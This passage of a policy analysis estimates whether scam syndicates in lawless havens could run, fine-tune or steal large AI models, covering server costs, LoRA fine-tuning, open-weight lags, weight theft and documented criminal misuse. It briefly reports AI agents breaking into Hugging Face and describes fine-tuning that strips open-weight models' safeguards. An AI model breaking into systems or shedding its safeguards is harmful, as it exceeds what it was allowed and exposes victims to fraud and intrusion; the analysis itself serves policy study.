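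Ordinary conversations put a lighter load on a server than coding agents do. A coding agent sends an average of about 27,000 tokens with each request, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, while a chat might need only a few thousand. People also take time to reply. If the B300 server can produce 20 tokens a second for each of 384 agents, its total output is 7,680 tokens a second. A chat in which the person writes once a minute and receives a 60-token reply, about 45 English words, uses an average of one token a second, so the server could handle about 7,700 such chats at once. If the model spent another 540 tokens reasoning before each reply, the number would fall to about 770.

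Someone could use a smaller model for work that doesn't require the best one available, such as writing convincing messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, and if it stores them as compactly as V4 Pro, it would take up about 150 gigabytes and fit on one B300. DeepSeek reports that Flash reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading commercial models of late 2025. DeepSeek's own tests may overstate Flash's abilities, and Flash does worse than V4 Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

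### From one server to 20 megawatts

The table extends the example to 100 servers and then to about 1,000, which is roughly what a 20-megawatt site could power.

| | One server | 100 servers | About 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 chips | 8 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 17 to 22 kilowatts | 1.7 to 2.2 megawatts | About 20 megawatts |
| Cost at the April U.S. price | $550,000 | $55 million | $550 million |
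| Cost at the highest November price in China | $3.4 million | $340 million | $3.4 billion |
| Coding agents at once | About 400 | About 40,000 | About 400,000 |
| Short conversations at once, without reasoning | About 8,000 | About 800,000 | About 8 million |

The costs exclude buildings, generators and networking. The largest estimate of the number of agents is uncertain, but Nvidia's result for its GB300 rack gives a similar order of magnitude. That result is equivalent to 61,400 agents per megawatt of power drawn by the chips and their memory. If half of a 20-megawatt site's power reached the chips and memory, the site could serve about 600,000 agents.

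A server is expensive by the standards of a scam operation. Hieu estimates that equipping one worker costs $267, so the American price of one server would equip about 2,000 workers. The group in the Thanh Hoa hotel took nearly $2 million from victims, which is less than the highest Chinese price for one server. But a syndicate with revenue in the billions could afford 100 servers at either price.

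A hundred servers would need modest power, less than half of the roughly five megawatts that a compound of 10,000 people would use at the earlier estimate of 500 watts each. Generators could run the servers on less than half a tanker truck of diesel a day. The servers could handle about 800,000 short conversations, more than two for each of the roughly 350,000 scam workers that U.S. prosecutors cite for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

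MIRI's argument that outsiders couldn't run high-end models at a competitive cost holds up for a company selling access. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it and $4.25 for a customer who rents it at retail. A group that paid $3.4 million for a server, used it for three years and ran it on diesel would spend nearly $17 an hour per chip.

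But the group could still find the server cheap compared with labor. At that price the server costs about $134 an hour, or 35 cents for each of 384 agents. A scammer promised $900 a month for 300 hours of work would cost $3 an hour. An agent may not be able to replace a person, though, and if the group used only a tenth of the server's capacity, each hour of an agent's work would cost $3.50. The price of smuggled chips would therefore discourage small groups more than large ones.

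Inference also avoids the main engineering problem of training, because each server can hold a complete copy of the model and work alone. A failure interrupts only that server's users. A group could add servers one at a time and put them in different buildings, so that the others keep running if one building loses power. Text needs little bandwidth, and 7,680 tokens a second takes about a quarter of a megabit per second.

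If a group had to leave, one or two large trucks could carry 100 servers, which weigh about 17 tonnes. The cargo would be worth $55 million or more, so the protector's men might still steal it at the checkpoints. But the group wouldn't have to abandon a power plant or halt a months-long training run. A site that runs a model is therefore harder to move than a scam office but easier to move than a training site, and it is closer to the scam office if it has only a few servers.

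### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Fine-tuning can use the same kind of server, usually for hours instead of years. It is cheaper than pretraining mostly because it uses far less text. Fine-tuning V4 Pro on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/330,000 of the compute used to pretrain it. The B300 server, running at 20% of its 16-bit peak speed, could do this in a little over two hours, for about $80 at the retail rental price.

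Memory is a bigger problem than computation. In ordinary training, the chips have to store the weights, the latest corrections to them, and running averages of past corrections. This commonly takes 16 bytes per weight, so training all of V4 Pro's weights would need about 26 terabytes of memory, which would take at least 12 B300 servers.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A layer of a model contains large grids of weights, and if one such grid is *W*, the modified model uses

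*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* a short, wide one. Multiplying them produces a correction the same size as *W*. If *W* has 7,168 rows and columns, it contains about 51 million weights. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the two together contain about 229,000, or 0.4% as many. Only these need the extra memory for training.

When Microsoft researchers applied a fine-tuning method called LoRA to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the file for each customized version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One skilled person could therefore fine-tune a model and send the changes to many people who already have the original. LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces file size, because every token still has to pass through the whole model.

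Fine-tuning can need very little computation even without LoRA. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 worked problems, mostly in mathematics. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour. The fine-tuned model did much better than the original on competition mathematics. The $14 doesn't cover the work of choosing the 1,000 examples from a collection of 59,000, or the experiments needed to learn which choices worked.

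DeepSeek V4 Pro is 50 times larger than that Qwen model, and spreading its experts over several chips makes it harder to train. A haven group would probably need experienced people, though far fewer than for pretraining. It would also need good examples of the behavior it wanted. A few engineers could handle the computing, but collecting and checking the examples might take longer than the training run.

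Further training can also weaken an open-weight model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a user can change the weights that store this training. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place can make safeguards more durable. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from a model's pretraining data. The model resisted learning the missing material through as many as 300 million tokens of further training, far more than the other safeguards in the comparison withstood.

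That approach works best for a specialized subject that a developer can separate from the rest. It would do little against fraud, because a scammer needs the model to be friendly, fluent and convincing. Honest users may need the same abilities, so removing them would ruin the product.

### What a stolen model lacks

Free programs can run V4 Pro, chipmakers adapt their software to it, and Artificial Analysis says that settings for running it improved almost daily after its release. A haven could use this work as easily as any other user. A model stolen from a company that keeps its weights private might come as weights alone, without this support.

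The thief would need to know exactly how the model combines those weights, and would need software that could run those calculations on the available chips. Some developers run their models on chips that outsiders can't easily buy, so the thief might have to rewrite software for different hardware. Poor software would still work, but it might serve only a fraction of the users at a much higher cost. Experienced engineers, helped by AI coding systems, could probably solve these problems for a model of ordinary design. An unusual design could take much longer, especially without help from someone at the original company.

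Commercial chatbots also rely on systems around the model, such as web search, tools for running code and software that checks answers. Many of these have free substitutes, but there is no free substitute for the developer's future improvements.

### How quickly a copy ages

DeepSeek estimated that the preview of V4 Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. A copy of that preview was out of date by the time DeepSeek released the August version. According to vLLM, the preview scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and the August version scored 62.7. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 72.1 to 87.9. DeepSeek built the August version on the same basic structure, so much of the gain probably came from further training.

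Anyone could download that update because DeepSeek published it. Someone with a stolen copy of a private model would have to steal the next version too, or improve the old one. Larger models also keep appearing. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 in July, according to SemiAnalysis. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is most of the memory in a B300 server and more than eight H200s can hold.

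How much a copied model's age matters depends on its use. A model that can write a convincing message today will probably still be able to do so in three years, though its knowledge of current events will need updating. It would become less useful for hacking sooner, because companies fix the software flaws it knows about and use newer models to find others.

If a halt stopped legal developers from training better models, a copy of the best existing model would stay near the frontier for as long as the halt held. It might also become cheaper to use, since people would still be allowed to improve the software that runs it. The copy would therefore keep more of its value under a successful treaty than if developers were free to compete.

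### Reinforcement learning as a middle case

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to high scores on its tasks, can cost far more than these examples. Each attempt can run to thousands of tokens, and the model may need many attempts at a task before it produces one worth learning from. The developer pays to generate every attempt, including the failures.

DeepSeek used this method to make R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. It reported using 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $294,000. If the chips averaged 20% of their peak speed, they performed about 10²³ FLOP, which is the draft agreement's limit for further training of an existing model.

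A single B300 server would need most of a year to match that work. A cluster of 512 H100s could do it in about 12 days and would need about 0.7 megawatts. At $31,000 a chip, the cluster would cost $16 million. A large syndicate in a weak haven could afford and power this cluster, but not a frontier site. It would still have to find people who could make the training work.

Further training can take far more computation for newer models. DeepSeek said it spent more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on the later training of DeepSeek-V3.2. For Grok 4, xAI indicated that reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pretraining. If reinforcement learning made up half of the model's estimated total, it used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2,500 times the draft's limit for further training. The 20-megawatt training site described earlier would need about 500 days to do that much computation. A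 group attempting this on a stolen model would skip pretraining but still need a large training site.

| Further training | Approximate computation | Compared with the draft's 10²³ FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro on 100 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Less than a thousandth |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10²³ FLOP | About equal |
| Reinforcement learning for Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,500 times |

A group that copies a model therefore avoids the cost of training it to its present level, but may still have to pay to improve it. How much the group could improve the model would also depend on whether it could score the model's outputs. A program can check a mathematical answer or test a piece of code within seconds. A scammer may not know for weeks whether a conversation has worked, and the result depends on the victim as well as the messages, so reinforcement learning would get slower and less reliable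 feedback for fraud than for code.

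## Would a haven give criminals anything they cannot get elsewhere?

A gang can use AI without owning a server by opening an account with a chatbot company, stealing someone else's access, or renting a machine to run an open-weight model. A haven is useful only if these other routes are worse or someone closes them.

### How criminals use AI now

Criminals mostly use AI for work they were already doing. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in July that groups in Southeast Asia use AI to write phishing messages, translate them to reach victims in many languages at once, and fake faces and voices during live calls, according to Fortune. Europol described similar uses in its 2025 assessment of organized crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people whose accounts the company closed that year were adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building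 new ones around it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes in unusual detail a scam network probably operating in or around Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand. Its staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, invent lovers and investment experts, and forge passports and trading screens. Some also used it for office work, such as recording workers' debts and fines and advertising "chatter" jobs that came with flights and work permits. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp and banned the accounts. As an American company, it could cut off the scammers' AI even if protection in Cambodia kept the police away from them.

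Hackers have used commercial models too. In 2025, criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, stole AI access keys from several victims. An access key lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

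Other cases involve open-weight models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that two chatbots criminals were selling as WormGPT were xAI's Grok and Mixtral, an open-weight French model, both with altered instructions. The same year, Ukrainian officials found malware that got its commands from a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a lawful hosting site. They linked it to Russian military intelligence, so it was probably espionage, but a criminal could use the same service. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

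| Case | Model | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Scam network around Poipet, 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's service |
| Extortion of 17 organizations, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's service |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Claude | Anthropic's service, partly through a stolen key |
| WormGPT chatbots, 2025 | Grok and Mixtral | xAI's service for Grok; unknown for Mixtral |
| Malware used against Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen | Hugging Face |
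| Attacks in 14 countries, 2026 | DeepSeek | Unknown |

None of these cases clearly involved a group's own accelerators, in a haven or elsewhere. But the evidence is skewed, because AI companies can see misuse only of the models they host. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a gang running DeepSeek on a private server would not appear in such a study. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, published by the UN's crime research institute, finds no systematic evidence of how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them. The share of criminals using each route is therefore unknown, though the commercial routes are in regular use.

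### Comparing the routes

An ordinary account is the cheapest way to use a leading model. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, puts the price of access to frontier models at several hundred dollars. But the company that runs the model can read what users write, refuse their requests and close their accounts. Losing an account may be only a nuisance for a scammer who wants a message translated, but it is worse for a hacker in the middle of an attack.

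A thief can use a stolen key for free until the owner notices the bill or the company notices the misuse. Criminals also sell stolen access. Microsoft sued a network that had collected exposed keys from Microsoft customers and resold access to the company's AI services, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. They did not need to gather in one haven to do this.

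Open-weight models are also available from hosting companies, often at very low prices. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared several models on simulated attacks, with each run using up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the earlier estimate, a server in a haven could cost $134 an hour, which would pay for more than 110 of the DeepSeek runs. A hosting company can close an account, as OpenAI can, but the customer can go to another company that offers the same model.

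A group that wants more privacy can rent a whole server. At the retail price of $4.25 an hour per chip, eight B300s would cost $34 an hour, or about $24,500 a month. The rental company knows who is paying but doesn't normally read the model's output. The group can also buy a server, which is legal in most countries and avoids the rental company altogether.

| Route | Approximate cost | Capability | Who can cut it off | Need for a haven |
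|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | Tens to hundreds of dollars a month | Best available to the public | The AI company | None |
| Stolen key or account | The victim pays, or a reseller charges a fee | Same | The AI company or the key's owner | None |
| Open-weight model on a host's service | $1.19 for a long run | Some months behind | The host, though others offer the same model | None |
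| Open-weight model on a rented server | $34 an hour | Same | The landlord | Little |
| Own server in an ordinary country | $550,000 at the April U.S. price | Same | Police, if they find it | Little |
| Own server in a haven | Up to $3.4 million | Same | The protector, or neighbors that cut power or internet service | Complete |

Running a model on a server in a haven currently gives criminals little that they can't get elsewhere. The main advantage is that police can't easily seize the server, but this matters less to criminals who rent servers abroad, because they don't own the hardware. A haven still protects the people who use the model from arrest, wherever the model runs.

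### How far behind are open-weight models?

The cheap, private routes rely on open-weight models, so their value depends on how good those models are. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. That gap is about the same size as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and it may be larger in practice. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months.

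In AISI's separate tests of hacking ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. No defenders tried to stop the attack, so the test doesn't show what either model could do against a well-protected company. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

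Like the aging of a copied model, this lag matters much more to a hacker than to a scammer, but it is short. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and limited who could use it. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model anyone could download had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Epoch AI's results support their finding. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

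The supply of such models may not last. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that China has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says this lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous version's score. No outsider has checked these results. Criminals will keep their copies of older models even if restrictions like these hold back future ones.

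### Who could steal a closed model?

A group that wanted the very best model on its own hardware would have to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, sorted possible thieves into five classes by their resources:

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
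| Lone professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| Capable state, routine operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The largest scam syndicates could spend far more than $1 million, but money alone wouldn't put them in the fourth class, because the state attackers RAND describes can also intercept communications and work under legal protection. Few scam bosses employ experienced hackers, although they could hire some.

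AI may be narrowing the gaps between these classes. Anthropic says AI has collapsed the difference in labor and tools between state operations and individuals. In one of its ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical, and most victims have weaker security than a leading AI laboratory. Still, ten people with good AI agents may now be able to do what RAND expected of a larger team.

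Laboratories have improved their defenses too. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, but not the most capable states or certain insiders. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. At a limit of ten megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives the company time to notice the theft.

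Insiders can avoid some of these barriers. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He didn't take a model's weights, but a syndicate could try to bribe or threaten someone with similar access.

Two well-known leaks of weights also came from people who had permission to use them. Someone posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, after Meta had shared it with researchers, and an employee of a customer leaked a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither was the best model of its time. When RAND's study appeared that May, no criminal group was publicly known to have stolen frontier weights. A theft since then could have gone unreported because the company did not notice it or wanted to protect its reputation.

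A ransomware group that did steal a laboratory's weights might threaten to publish them rather than run them. Such groups already know how to extort companies this way, and a laboratory might pay a great deal to prevent publication. The group would need a hard drive and protection from arrest, but no accelerators. If it wanted to use the model, its advantage over people using free models would last only until open-weight models caught up, perhaps four to eight months later.

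A halt on frontier training would preserve that lead, because nobody could legally train better open-weight models. Stealing weights would therefore become more attractive just as governments were relying on labs to keep those weights secure.

### What a treaty could close

The draft agreement's inspections of large clusters would make it harder to rent a server anonymously. But the draft would still let people run DeepSeek V4 Pro on their own small server in an ordinary city, so a haven would mainly help groups that wanted more capacity.

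Governments could go further by registering small servers and making hosting companies remove the most dangerous models, but this would burden honest users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation, so its staff used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

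If governments accepted those costs, a haven would become much more useful. A hundred servers use about two megawatts and fit on one or two trucks, so a militia could protect them much as it protects scam offices. Their owner could also sell access to criminals in other countries, as bulletproof hosts already do with ordinary servers. Scam offices need protection wherever their staff work, but one permissive territory could supply a model to customers worldwide. Governments would have to close nearly every such site, because customers could switch to any that survived.

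That service would be easier to disrupt than scam offices are. Customers would reach it over the internet, so network companies could block its known addresses, although the owner could change them. The owner would also have to buy chips that a stricter treaty had made scarce, and keep them where the protector could take them. These problems would limit the number of sites and raise their prices, but a few sites could be enough for customers with no alternative.

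A strong haven could offer the same service with less risk. Russian authorities could ignore complaints about a local company that rented servers to criminals. The company would have to compete with Sberbank and Yandex for chips, but 100 servers is far fewer than a frontier site would need.

### Would scam compounds buy accelerators?

Scam compounds would have a stronger reason to buy chips if AI could replace their workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study, suggests that it could replace many of them. Based on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside romance scams, the study concluded that 87% of the labor was routine conversation that AI could readily take over. In a separate experiment, volunteers chatted for a week with a person and an AI model without knowing which was which. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human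 operators. The experiment was small and took no money from anyone, whereas a real victim has much more to lose and more reason to become suspicious.

Actual scams seem to be only partly automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and messages that staff generated with ChatGPT. The Poipet network was still advertising for chatters while it used AI. Lucente, citing Interpol, describes systems increasingly able to run a whole fraud, from choosing targets to taking their money. But he says policy is still based largely on striking individual cases.

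Suppose a compound with 10,000 workers replaced 87% of them with AI. At the $900 a month promised in the Shan State camp, it would save about $7.8 million a month in pay. If each of the 8,700 replaced workers had been handling ten conversations at once, with a reply every minute in each, the AI would have to handle 87,000. Most people couldn't manage ten at that pace, so the table probably overstates the number of servers needed. It uses the earlier estimates for a B300 server and leaves out the cost of power and engineers.

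| | Replies without reasoning | Replies after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Servers needed | 12 | 113 |
| Rent per month | $0.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Purchase at the April U.S. price | $6.6 million | $62 million |
| Purchase at the highest November price in China | $41 million | $384 million |
| Months of saved pay needed to cover the highest price | 5 | 49 |

Accelerators bought at the highest price might take five months or four years to pay for themselves, depending on how much reasoning the model does before it replies. Renting would pay for itself immediately in either case. A compound that expected a raid within a year would not make a purchase that took four years to pay off. Trafficked workers who never receive their promised pay would also cost less to keep than the calculation assumes. So compounds that automated would probably become large customers for AI well before they bought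 accelerators. They would buy accelerators if they could no longer rent them, and perhaps if hosting companies kept cutting them off.

Automation would also give scam-center owners less reason to be in a haven. An owner with 1,300 willing staff instead of 10,000 captives could spread them among villas. A UNODC official says Cambodia's authorities already find scam centers in villas harder to police. A small team in a villa could rent a model hosted in another country. If a treaty closed ordinary rentals, the team could buy access from a server room in a haven without moving there.
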